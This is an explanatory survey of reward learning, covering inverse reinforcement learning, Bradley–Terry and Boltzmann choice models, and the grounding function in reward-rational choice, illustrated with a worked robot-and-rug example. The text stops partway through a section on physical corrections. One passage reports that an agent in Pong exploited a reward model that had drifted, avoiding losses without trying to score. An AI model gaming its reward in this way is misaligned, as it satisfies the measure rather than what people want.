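# Grounding functions in reward learning: how different kinds of human feedback are turned into utilities

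## Rewards, trajectories and the first feedback models, 2000 to 2019

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants a machine to do from the person's feedback, which can be a demonstration of the task, a choice between two recordings of the machine's behaviour, a push on a robot's arm or a press of its stop button. These methods use the feedback to estimate a reward function, which assigns a number to the machine's behaviour, and the machine then acts to get as much reward as it can. The reward function scores only behaviour, so a press of a stop button has no score until someone decides which behaviour it stands for. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) named this mapping from feedback to behaviour the grounding function in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Most of the field's mathematics grew out of the two oldest kinds of feedback, demonstrations and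 pairwise preferences, which hardly need a grounding function because the person indicates the behaviour directly.

### States, returns and a rug

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error on a task that researchers describe as a Markov decision process. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition, in which the process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run of the agent, and a segment is a contiguous piece of a trajectory. The return of either is the sum of the rewards along it.

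Suppose a robot has to cross a room. Each move subtracts 1 from its return, standing still subtracts nothing and reaching the goal adds 10. A rug lies in the way, and each rug cell the robot enters subtracts a further penalty p. The owner knows whether p is 0, 3 or 6, but the robot does not. Path A goes straight across in four moves (floor, rug, rug, goal), so it returns 10 − 4 − 2p = 6 − 2p. Path B goes round the rug in six moves and returns 4 whatever the penalty is. An owner who does not mind the robot crossing the rug (p = 0) should therefore prefer A, which returns 2 more than B. With a penalty of 3, A returns 0 and B is better by 4. The example simplifies a gridworld in Jeon and colleagues' paper, where the robot has to learn separate weights for going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal.

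The owner of this robot could type in p directly, but for most tasks nobody can write down the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward has to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well without doing what people want. Driving is hard for a different reason, which Abbeel and Ng (2004) describe in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: a driver can list what matters but may find it difficult to specify the exact trade-offs.

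The argument for learning a reward instead of copying the person's behaviour goes back to Ng and Russell (2000). Their *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, calls the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If someone moves the rug, a robot that learned p can plan a new route, while one that memorised path B will keep making a detour that is now pointless.

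### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning takes behaviour as given and asks which reward functions would make it optimal. Ng and Russell first answered this for an expert who makes no mistakes and whose whole policy is available. Label the actions so that the expert's action in every state is a₁, let P with subscript a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and let R list the reward of each state. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

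$$P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V \ \text{ in every state, where } \ V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V.$$

Here V lists the expected discounted return from each state if the agent keeps acting like the expert. This return is the reward in that state plus the discounted return from wherever a₁ leads. The left side of the inequality is the expected return after one step of a₁, and the right side is the expected return after one step of a. The condition therefore means that deviating from a₁ for a single step does not increase the expected return from any state.

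Too many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere passes because it makes every policy optimal. In the rug example, if an owner who never errs demonstrates B, then 4 ≥ 6 − 2p, so p ≥ 1, and penalties of 3 and 6 both remain possible. They make up the feasible reward set, which is the set of reward functions consistent with the feedback when the person never errs.

Ng and Russell broke such ties with two heuristics. One favours rewards under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by as much as possible, within a bound on the size of rewards. The other favours small rewards that are zero in most states. Together they turn the search into a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently. But neither heuristic is based on anything about the person. On its own, the first would choose a penalty of 6 over 3 because 6 widens the difference in reward between the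 two routes.

Mistakes are the other weakness. If the owner walks A one day and B the next, faultlessness requires the two returns to be equal, which happens only at p = 1, and that is not among the candidates. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption. Their expert takes action a in state s with probability

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\big(\alpha\, Q^*(s, a, R)\big),$$

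where Q* is the expected return from taking a and acting optimally from then on, Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, and α expresses confidence in the expert's ability to pick good actions. The formula gives a likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour if a given reward function were the true one. Multiplying the likelihood by a prior over reward functions gives, after normalisation, a posterior: a degree of belief in every candidate in place of one arbitrary winner. The older method turns up inside the new one. When the expert is optimal and the whole policy is available, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the single most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, a prior that expects most rewards to be near zero.

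Ramachandran and Amir also proved that an agent can minimise its expected loss over the posterior by finding the optimal policy for the average reward function. They tested the method on random decision problems of 10 to 1,000 states, with two kinds of slightly suboptimal simulated expert. It recovered both rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. Because the experts were simulated, the experiment supports the inference procedure but does not test whether the exponential model describes people.

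Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, moved the exponential from single actions to whole trajectories. They describe a trajectory ζ by its feature counts f(ζ). For path A these would be four moves, two rug cells and one arrival at the goal. The return is then a weighted sum θ·f(ζ), and the unknowns are the weights θ. Many distributions over trajectories reproduce the average feature counts of the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference beyond what the counts require, and for a deterministic world it has the form

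$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f(\zeta))}{\sum_{\zeta'} \exp(\theta \cdot f(\zeta'))}.$$

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts expected under the model. If the demonstrator steps on the rug less often than the model predicts, fitting lowers the rug's weight until the two counts match.

The trajectory-level model makes different predictions from the action-level model. Ziebart and colleagues give an example in which three equally good roads connect two points, and two of the roads share their first stretch. If drivers choose action by action, their trips split evenly at the first fork and again at the second, so the separate road gets 50% of the trips and the other two get 25% each. On the way back, the forks come in a different order and the percentages change. The trajectory-level model gives each road a third of the trips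 in both directions.

Their data came from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, whose GPS units recorded more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. On 7,403 held-out trips, the most likely route under the maximum-entropy model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the action-level model and 72.4% for a plain fastest-route rule. This gain in route prediction is modest, but the model has a clearer advantage in the probability it gives to the routes drivers took, with an average log probability of −6.85 against −7.91 for the action-level model. To save computation, they fitted the model by comparing each demonstrated route with a smaller class of reasonably good routes, so they were already deciding which alternatives the driver had turned down.

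The formula above is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes, so Ziebart and colleagues needed an approximation for random ones. A later variant, maximum causal entropy, handles random outcomes by letting each choice depend only on what the agent has seen so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

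### Pairwise preferences and the Boltzmann choice rule

Demonstrating a task requires being able to do it. Judging which of two attempts is better asks less of the person, and statisticians had a model for such judgements long before anyone wanted to train robots. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Every item i has a positive strength π, and i beats j with probability

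$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

The Bradley–Terry model can be derived by assuming that odds multiply along a chain, so that if i beats j at 3 to 1 and j beats k at 2 to 1, then i beats k at 6 to 1. Log odds then add, and they can do so consistently over all triples only if each is the difference between two numbers, one per item. In the Bradley–Terry model, an item's number is log π. The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same form in 1959 from an axiom about larger sets of options, under which an option's probability is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. This implies that the odds between two options do not change when a third is added. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, which is older, uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar, so convenience is a fair reason for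 choosing between them.

Write each strength as an exponential and the demonstration models and the preference model share one formula. If the person chooses from a choice set C, and U(c) is the utility of option c, the number that the feedback model assigns to it, then

$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, U(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, U(c'))}.$$

This is the Boltzmann choice rule. The rationality coefficient β plays the part of Ramachandran and Amir's α: at β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best option, which brings back the hard constraints of 2000. For two options the rule reduces to

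$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,(U(B) - U(A))\big)}.$$

With the return as utility, the owner of the robot chooses B over A with these probabilities:

| Rug penalty p | Return of A | Return of B | P(B) at β = 0.1 | P(B) at β = 0.5 | P(B) at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 6 | −6 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The two-option formula depends only on the difference in utility, which limits what we can learn from a comparison. Both paths end at the goal, so the reward of 10 cancels, and changing it to 1,000 or 0 would not affect the owner's predicted choice. A demonstration carries information about the goal if the choice set includes trajectories that never reach it. Adding 1 to the reward of every move would raise A's return by 4 and B's by 6, which shifts the preference, but it would change nothing between two segments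 of equal length. Because β only multiplies utility, doubling all rewards and halving β gives identical predictions, so choices alone cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

Suppose the robot now learns the penalty from the owner's choices, with β fixed at 0.5 and equal initial belief in the three penalties. The owner picks B once. The likelihoods are the entries in the β = 0.5 column, and dividing each by their sum gives beliefs of 0.13, 0.41 and 0.46 for penalties of 0, 3 and 6. This one choice makes indifference to the rug unlikely but gives almost no evidence about whether the penalty is 3 or 6. The average penalty is now about 4, so by Ramachandran and Amir's result the robot should take path B.

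Mistakes help to settle the rest. A faultless owner would choose B every time under either penalty, so comparisons between these two paths could never distinguish a penalty of 3 from one of 6. If the owner instead picks B in 18 of 20 independent comparisons, the two lapses are about what we would expect under a penalty of 3 and very surprising under 6. The result is roughly 36 times as likely under 3 as under 6. If p could take any value, the best fit would be 3.2, where the model also gives path A a one in ten chance of being chosen. However, this method infers the size of a preference from the error rate, so it depends on the assumed β. If we are wrong about how error-prone the owner is, our estimate of the rug penalty will be wrong too.

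Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann rule as the maximum-entropy distribution for someone who settles for an option that is, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin means a lower β. This derivation makes the rule a sensible default when nothing else is known about the person's errors, but it is not evidence that people's errors follow this rule.

### From rated items to segments of behaviour

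Bradley and Terry's items each had their own strength. An agent produces endless new behaviour, and nobody can rate all of it. Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, therefore made strength a function of what happens in the segment. A neural network r̂ predicts a reward for each observation o and action a, and a segment's utility is the plain sum of these predictions:

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

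This is the Boltzmann rule with β set to 1, so the scale is learned as part of the network's output. Later papers dispute whether people judge a clip by its sum of rewards.

The system runs three processes side by side. The agent acts and trains on the predicted reward. A person watches pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marks one as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. The system discards pairs that can't be compared. The network adjusts to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a clear preference is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. In the rug example, with β at 0.5, if the person chooses B, the loss is 0.13 for a model with penalty 3 and 1.31 for a model with penalty 0, so training raises the penalty.

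Christiano and colleagues modified the choice rule to assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Under the original formula, the error rate falls towards zero as the difference in utility grows, but people occasionally press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. For the rug owner with penalty 3, the change lowers the probability of choosing B from 0.88 to 0.84, and it caps every predicted probability at 0.95. They also normalised the predicted rewards, because comparisons don't determine their offset.

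The method worked on tasks far harder than those in earlier experiments with human feedback. Across eight simulated robotics tasks, with 700 human comparisons each, it came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, although there was no obvious way to write a reward for a backflip. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. On Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

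Much of the evidence came from a synthetic labeller, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. Its labels fit the assumed utility by construction, so good results with it show that the learning method works, but not whether people judge clips that way. The results with human labels are more direct evidence on that question, but each comes from a single run, and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the robotics tasks. On most robotics tasks, human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient. On the Ant task, human labels did better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

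In the paper's ablations, fitting the network to comparisons worked better than fitting it to numerical scores on the robotics tasks, even when the scores were the true returns. On Atari, neither was consistently better. When all comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model went wrong in ways the agent exploited. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. People therefore had to keep labelling while the agent trained. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) objects to this need for thousands of labels under constant human supervision.

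### A separate loss for every signal

By 2019 there were many other kinds of feedback, each with its own objective. For example, a trainer might watch an agent and press "good" or "bad". Zhang and colleagues' survey describes one method that treats the press as a judgment of whether the action was optimal, another that treats it as the value of a hidden reward function, and a third that treats it as a measure of how much the action improves on the agent's current policy. These interpretations lead to different update rules, and in tests with simulated feedback, convergence depended critically on whether the trainer's feedback matched the assumed interpretation. None of the three methods included a term for demonstrations or comparisons.

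Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined the two oldest signals, demonstrations and comparisons, and had to design much of the combination by hand. The agent first imitates an expert's demonstrations. It then plays, an annotator compares clips of its play, and a reward model learns from the comparisons with Christiano and colleagues' loss. The agent goes through the demonstrations again, this time with predicted rewards attached, before the main loop of playing, comparing and retraining begins. Throughout, the demonstrations also shape the policy through a separate loss, which pushes the estimated value of the expert's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin and is weighted against the other losses by a constant. In the basic version, the reward model does not learn from the demonstrations.

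Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and reached a superhuman level in two, Pong and Enduro. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player must explore for a long time before scoring.

A further variant did let demonstrations inform the reward. It paired clips of the agent's early play with clips from the demonstrations and automatically labelled the demonstration clip as better. This helped in the three games where exploration is hardest. It hurt performance in Breakout, because the demonstration clips were labelled better even though the human player had not used the strong tactic of tunnelling behind the wall of bricks. A likelihood with a separate β for the demonstrator could have given less weight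 to a mediocre player's clips. Instead, the automatic labels entered the loss exactly as an annotator's judgements did, and the relative influence of the demonstrator and the annotator depended on the number of generated pairs, a hand-set weight and the order of the training stages. Adding a third kind of feedback would have required another loss, another weight and a place in that order.

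## 2020: the grounding function and reward-rational choice

Jeon and colleagues proposed a way to add a new kind of feedback without inventing a new loss for it. They treat every signal as a choice the person made from a set of options, and they score each option by the robot behaviour it stands for. To use a new signal, a designer must decide what else the person could have done and which behaviour each option means. The same formula then turns any signal into a likelihood. Jeon and colleagues work this out for ten kinds of feedback, one of them hypothetical, although they had to change a few older methods to fit.

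### Options and what they stand for

The options make up the choice set C. In a comparison the set is explicit, because the person sees both trajectories. In a demonstration it is implicit, and the designer assumes the person chose from all the trajectories they could have demonstrated. An implicit set lets the person search through far more options than anyone could display. But nobody observes the set, so the designer may guess it wrongly, and the robot will then infer the wrong reward.

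Write r(ξ) for the return of a trajectory ξ. A sentence such as "Do not go over the water", an example from Jeon and colleagues, has no return of its own, so it needs the grounding function ψ. This function maps each option in C to a probability distribution over trajectories, and the option's utility is the average return under that distribution:

$$U(c) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)].$$

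If an option stands for a single trajectory, its utility is that trajectory's return. Suppose the owner of the rug robot says "cross the room", and ψ assigns equal probability to paths A and B as ways of complying. With a rug penalty of 3, A has a return of 0 and B has a return of 4, so the sentence has a utility of 2, their average.

Jeon and colleagues borrowed the term "grounding" from the language grounding problem, in which a machine has to connect words to what it perceives. For example, Matuszek, FitzGerald and colleagues (2012), in *A Joint Model of Language and Perception for Grounded Attribute Learning*, describe a robot that faces a set of objects and hears "These are the yellow blocks". The robot has to connect "yellow" and "blocks" to what it perceives well enough to pick out the right objects. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, trained a neural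 network to turn a command into a reward function. The learned rewards transferred to new tasks, while policies learned directly from the commands performed poorly. In both projects the machine has to learn the connection between words and the world, whereas in the 2020 formalism the designer supplies ψ in advance and only the reward is unknown.

Putting the utility into the Boltzmann choice rule gives the probability that the person picks option c* if r is the true reward:

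$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}.$$

The model averages rewards inside the exponential. An instruction that leads to a very bad outcome half the time and a very good one the other half therefore scores the same as one that always leads to an outcome whose reward is the average of the two.

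Jeon and colleagues call a type of feedback a reward-rational choice if, given a grounding function, this formula can model it as a choice from an explicit or implicit set. This definition is loose enough that a designer free to pick C and ψ could make almost any signal qualify, so calling feedback a reward-rational choice does not by itself imply anything about how people behave. The predictions come from the particular choice set, grounding function and value of β, any of which can be wrong.

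### Why an exponential

The argument for the exponential starts from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, which means that they take an option that is good enough instead of finding the best one. Jeon and colleagues turn this into a constraint on averages. The person's expected utility falls short of the best available utility by a fixed amount ε:

$$\sum_{c \in C} P(c)\, U(c) = U_{\max} - \varepsilon.$$

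Many distributions over the options satisfy this equation. Jeon and colleagues, like Ziebart and colleagues before them, take the one with the highest entropy. To find it, attach a multiplier β to the constraint and a multiplier λ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and maximise

$$-\sum_{c} P(c) \log P(c) + \beta \Big( \sum_{c} P(c)\, U(c) - U_{\max} + \varepsilon \Big) + \lambda \Big( \sum_{c} P(c) - 1 \Big).$$

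Setting the derivative with respect to each P(c) to zero gives log P(c) = βU(c) + λ − 1. The probability of an option is therefore proportional to exp(βU(c)), which is the Boltzmann rule. The rationality coefficient β is the multiplier on the shortfall constraint.

The shortfall fixes β because expected utility rises steadily as β rises. (Its derivative with respect to β is the variance of U under the choice distribution, which is positive unless all the options tie.) Each ε between zero and the gap separating the best option from the worst therefore corresponds to exactly one β. With two options whose utilities differ by D, the person loses D whenever they pick the worse one, so ε = D/(1 + exp(βD)), and solving for β gives

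$$\beta = \frac{1}{D} \ln\Big( \frac{D}{\varepsilon} - 1 \Big).$$

With a rug penalty of 3, path B beats path A by 4. An owner who loses 0.48 on average has a β of 0.5. One who chooses at random loses 2 on average and has a β of 0. As the average loss approaches 0, β goes to infinity. An owner who picks the worse path more often than the better one would lose more than 2 on average and have a negative β.

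The derivation justifies the exponential shape for any one reward function, but not holding β constant while the robot compares reward functions. If the penalty were 6, path B would be better by 10, and the same average loss of 0.48 would mean a β of 0.30. If β stayed at 0.5, the owner would lose only 0.07 on average. A person with a fixed tolerance for loss therefore has a different β under each candidate reward, but reward learning normally uses one β for all of them.

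Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent. This holds only for satisficing on average, because a person who accepts any option above a threshold would never pick one below it, whereas the Boltzmann rule gives every option some probability. Gleave and Toyer mention another defence of maximum entropy, which treats prediction as a game. If an adversary can pick the true distribution from all those that satisfy the constraint, the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected log loss. This guarantee assumes that the constraint is correct.

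### From one choice to a belief about the reward

Each label is an observation about the reward, so the robot can update its belief with Bayes' rule. For a grounding that gives one trajectory per option,

$$P(r \mid c^*) = \frac{1}{Z} \cdot \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)} \cdot P(r),$$

where P(r) is the prior and Z makes the beliefs sum to 1. For the owner's choice of B over A, again with equal priors on the three penalties, the table sets the beliefs already worked out at β = 0.5 beside those for an owner who never errs:

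| Rug penalty p | r(B) − r(A) | Likelihood of choosing B, β = 0.5 | Belief after the choice, β = 0.5 | Belief after the choice, β → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

In this example, the robot learns about the rug only from the denominator. Path B never touches the rug, so it returns 4 under every penalty, and the numerator is the same in all three rows. The denominator changes with the penalty because it includes path A, which the owner could have chosen. A robot that left out the denominator would learn nothing from the choice. Leaving it out is tempting because the sum is often hard to compute. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, prove that leaving it out is harmless when it has the same value under every candidate reward. For rewards that are weighted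 sums of features, with weight vectors of length one, they show that this requires the feature vectors of the possible trajectories to form a sphere around zero, which is hard to arrange in practice. In their example of a robot learning to carry a cup, a robot that ignores the denominator and assumes a very high β always learns to hold the cup vertically, even when the person wants it horizontal.

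### The limit of a faultless person

To see what happens as β grows, divide the top and bottom of the choice rule by the numerator:

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{c \ne c^*} \exp\big(\beta\,(U(c) - U(c^*))\big)}.$$

If an alternative c is worse than c*, its term in the sum shrinks to zero. If it is better, its term grows without limit and drives the whole probability to zero. The only reward functions that survive are those that satisfy

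$$U(c^*) \ge U(c) \quad \text{for every } c \in C.$$

The label is now a list of inequalities, and the feasible reward set contains every reward that satisfies all of them. The last column of the table above shows the result for the rug.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ), each inequality rules out the weights on one side of a flat boundary, which makes the limit easy to analyze geometrically. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still uses the limit to put demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops into the same form, so that it can measure how much of the weight space each kind of feedback removes.

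Unlike the Bayesian limit, the inequalities don't account for ties. If c* ties for best with other options, the inequality holds and the reward function stays in the set. But the likelihood in that case tends to 1 divided by the number of tied options, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. A reward of zero everywhere, which passed Ng and Russell's test, makes all options tie, so its likelihood after a choice from 1,000 options is only 0.001.

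### Comparisons and demonstrations share a grounding

For a comparison or a demonstration, the person's choice is already a trajectory, so the grounding function is the identity, ψ(ξ) = ξ. The two kinds of feedback differ only in the choice set C. In a comparison, C contains the two trajectories shown. In a demonstration, C is Ξ, the set of all trajectories the person could have produced.

The larger set changes what the robot can learn. Suppose the robot has six time steps, so that path A is four moves and a two-step wait at the goal. It knows the rug penalty is 3 but not whether reaching the goal is worth 10 or 0. As before, the robot cannot learn which from a comparison of A with B, because the likelihood of choosing B is 0.88 either way. Suppose instead that the owner demonstrates B, and that the choice set also includes standing still for all six steps, which returns 0. If the goal is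 worth 10, the returns are 0 for A, 4 for B and 0 for standing still, and at β = 0.5 the owner demonstrates B with probability 0.79. If the goal is worth 0, the returns are −10, −6 and 0, and the probability drops to 0.05. The demonstration is about 17 times as likely if the goal is valuable, because the robot assumes that the owner could have stood still.

A single demonstration also produces many inequalities, one for each alternative. Larian and colleagues compared the feasible sets that different kinds of feedback leave in a small simulated environment. Demonstrations left the smallest set with five labels of each kind, but with unlimited labels the order reversed and comparisons left the smallest. This is because comparisons can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones, while an optimal demonstration only separates the best behaviour from the rest.

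Jeon and colleagues use a hypothetical feedback type to show how the method extends to new kinds of feedback. A person watches the robot's trajectory and picks the segment of length k that earned the most reward. The choice set is every segment of that length, and the grounding is again the identity, which is enough to determine the likelihood.

The denominator is hard to compute for demonstrations because the choice set is so large. A robot that can move in four directions or wait has 5⁶ = 15,625 action sequences over six steps, and a robot arm moving continuously has infinitely many trajectories. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, give this as a reason the formalism is often hard to implement, particularly when the reward is a non-linear function such as a neural network. Hoegerman and Losey call the problem doubly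 intractable, since the robot has to sum over everything the person might have done and also over every reward they might have had in mind. Practical methods replace the full sum with a sample of trajectories or with its largest term. Hoegerman and Losey prove that the error from using the largest term vanishes as β goes to infinity, because a faultless person's best option dominates the sum.

### Random outcomes call for actions

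So far, we have assumed that a person who chooses a trajectory gets that trajectory. This assumption fails when outcomes are random, for example because the robot might slip or another person might walk into the room. Ghosal and colleagues note that the person then responds to each new state as it occurs and cannot select a whole trajectory in advance.

An example from Gleave and Toyer shows how badly the trajectory model can fail when transitions are random. A traveller can take a safe two-step route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The shortcut's average payoff is about −50, so a sensible traveller would take the safe route. The obvious extension of the trajectory-level formula multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability of its random transitions. The lucky version of the shortcut then has a weight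 of ½ × exp(return), which is the same as subtracting 0.69 from its return, however bad the unlucky outcome is. If later rewards are discounted heavily enough, arriving early is worth more than 0.69, and the model predicts that the traveller will take the shortcut. A robot that relied on this model could treat the choice of the safe route as evidence against the traveller's actual reward.

Jeon and colleagues give the remedy in a footnote. The grounding function can map options to actions instead of trajectories, and the utility of an action is then its Q-value, the expected return from taking it and acting well afterward. The choice set shrinks to the actions available in the current state. A demonstration becomes a series of choices, each with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), as in Ramachandran and Amir's model, and the likelihood of the demonstration is the product of these probabilities.

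Chance outcomes no longer distort the likelihood, because the Q-value already averages over what might happen next. The denominator now has five terms per step instead of 15,625, but the robot must compute the Q-values under each candidate reward, which is itself a planning problem.

Researchers disagree about what "continuing well" should mean. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) follows Ramachandran and Amir in assuming optimal behaviour after the current action. Ghosal and colleagues use a "soft" Q-value, which assumes that the person will go on choosing noisily and adds a bonus for the randomness of those later choices. The soft version has a theoretical advantage that the optimal version lacks. Gleave and Toyer prove that when outcomes are deterministic and β is 1, multiplying the soft version's step-by-step probabilities gives exactly the trajectory-level formula.

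### Multiplying labels together

Once every signal has a likelihood under the same reward function, combining signals takes no new machinery. If the labels are independent of one another given the reward, the probability of seeing all n of them is the product

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\big(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c_i))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C_i} \exp\big(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c))\big)}.$$

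Each label has its own choice set, grounding function and rationality coefficient, and r is the only thing they share.

Suppose the owner has chosen B over A, and the next day a delivery blocks the way round, so the owner walks straight across the rug. We can treat this demonstration as a choice between path A, which returns 6 − 2p, and standing still, which returns 0. At β = 0.5, the demonstration has a likelihood of 0.95 for a penalty of 0, 0.50 for 3 and 0.05 for 6. Multiplying these by the beliefs from the comparison and normalising gives 0.34, 0.59 and 0.06. The comparison barely separated a penalty of 3 from one of 6, but the demonstration makes 6 much less likely, because an owner with that penalty would probably have stood still.

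If the owner demonstrates carelessly, with a β of 0.2 for that label, the beliefs are instead 0.24, 0.50 and 0.26. The coefficients therefore serve the same purpose as the hand-set weight that Ibarz and colleagues put on automatically generated labels. Someone still has to supply the coefficients, but they describe how often the person errs with each kind of feedback, which can be measured.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate a combination of three signals with a simulated robot arm, using the inequalities of the faultless limit. The arm has to trade off efficient movement against its distance from a person and from a table. They start with 1,371 candidate weightings of these three features and narrow them down in turn:

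1. The designer writes a proxy reward, a first attempt that gives all three features equal weight. It produces the right motion in two training environments. The robot treats it as evidence about behaviour in those two environments only, and keeps every weighting that would behave equally well there. Many of these go wrong in two test environments.
2. The robot shows an inefficient motion that stays too close to the table, and the person supplies an improved one. This removes weightings that sacrifice a lot of efficiency to stay near the table, and with them one of the bad motions in the test environments.
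3. The person compares two further motions and picks the more efficient. Every weighting that remains now produces the correct motion in all four environments.

The weights here define a cost, so the preferred motion must have a cost no higher than its alternative's. (The paper's formulas reverse the inequality, as would be correct for a reward.) The case study is a worked example with one set of true weights, and the researchers knew these weights and gave answers consistent with them. It shows that three very different signals can narrow the same set of rewards, but because the answers contained no mistakes, it could not test how well the product rule handles human error.

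The product rule also assumes that pieces of feedback are independent, which is often false of real feedback. If the owner decides once about the rug and then repeats the answer 20 times for consistency, the robot has one piece of evidence, which favours a penalty of 3 over 0 by a factor of 3.3. The product rule counts it as 20 pieces and gives a factor of about 20 billion. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a similar problem with scores, which may depend on the scores the person gave earlier. Jeon and colleagues consider independence natural when the robot decides which kind of feedback to request, but warn that it fails when the person can choose the kind, because that choice is itself informative.

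A robot that treats physical corrections as independent can learn the wrong objective. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. The person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing it away from an obstacle brings the arms closer together and squeezes the bag, which the person intends to fix with the next push. If the robot treats the pushes as independent, it learns from the first one that the person wants the bag squeezed. Li and colleagues instead assigned a likelihood to the whole sequence of corrections, based on the returns of all the intermediate trajectories minus the person's effort. In user studies online and with physical robots, this worked better than treating corrections separately or looking only at the final trajectory. The method still models feedback as a noisy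 choice, but each option is now a whole sequence, so the denominator has to cover every sequence the person might have given.

That extra difficulty helps explain why independence is still the usual assumption. Brown and colleagues kept it in 2025 when they extended the formalism to rankings, and Baur and colleagues also rely on it when they multiply the likelihoods of preferences, demonstrations, ratings and stops.

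## Corrections, praise, instructions and other feedback that is not a trajectory

When people push a robot's arm, praise the robot, tell it to keep off the rug or write it a reward function, their feedback is not a trajectory, so the grounding function can't be the identity. The same push can support opposite conclusions about the rug, depending on which behaviour the designer takes the push to mean.

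### Corrections and improvements

Roboticists traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common approach, the arm yields like a spring while someone pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that carries a mug too high above a table. Under impedance control, its owner has to keep pushing the arm down until the mug arrives. The paper proposes that the robot treat the push as evidence about its objective, because nobody would have pushed if the objective had been right.

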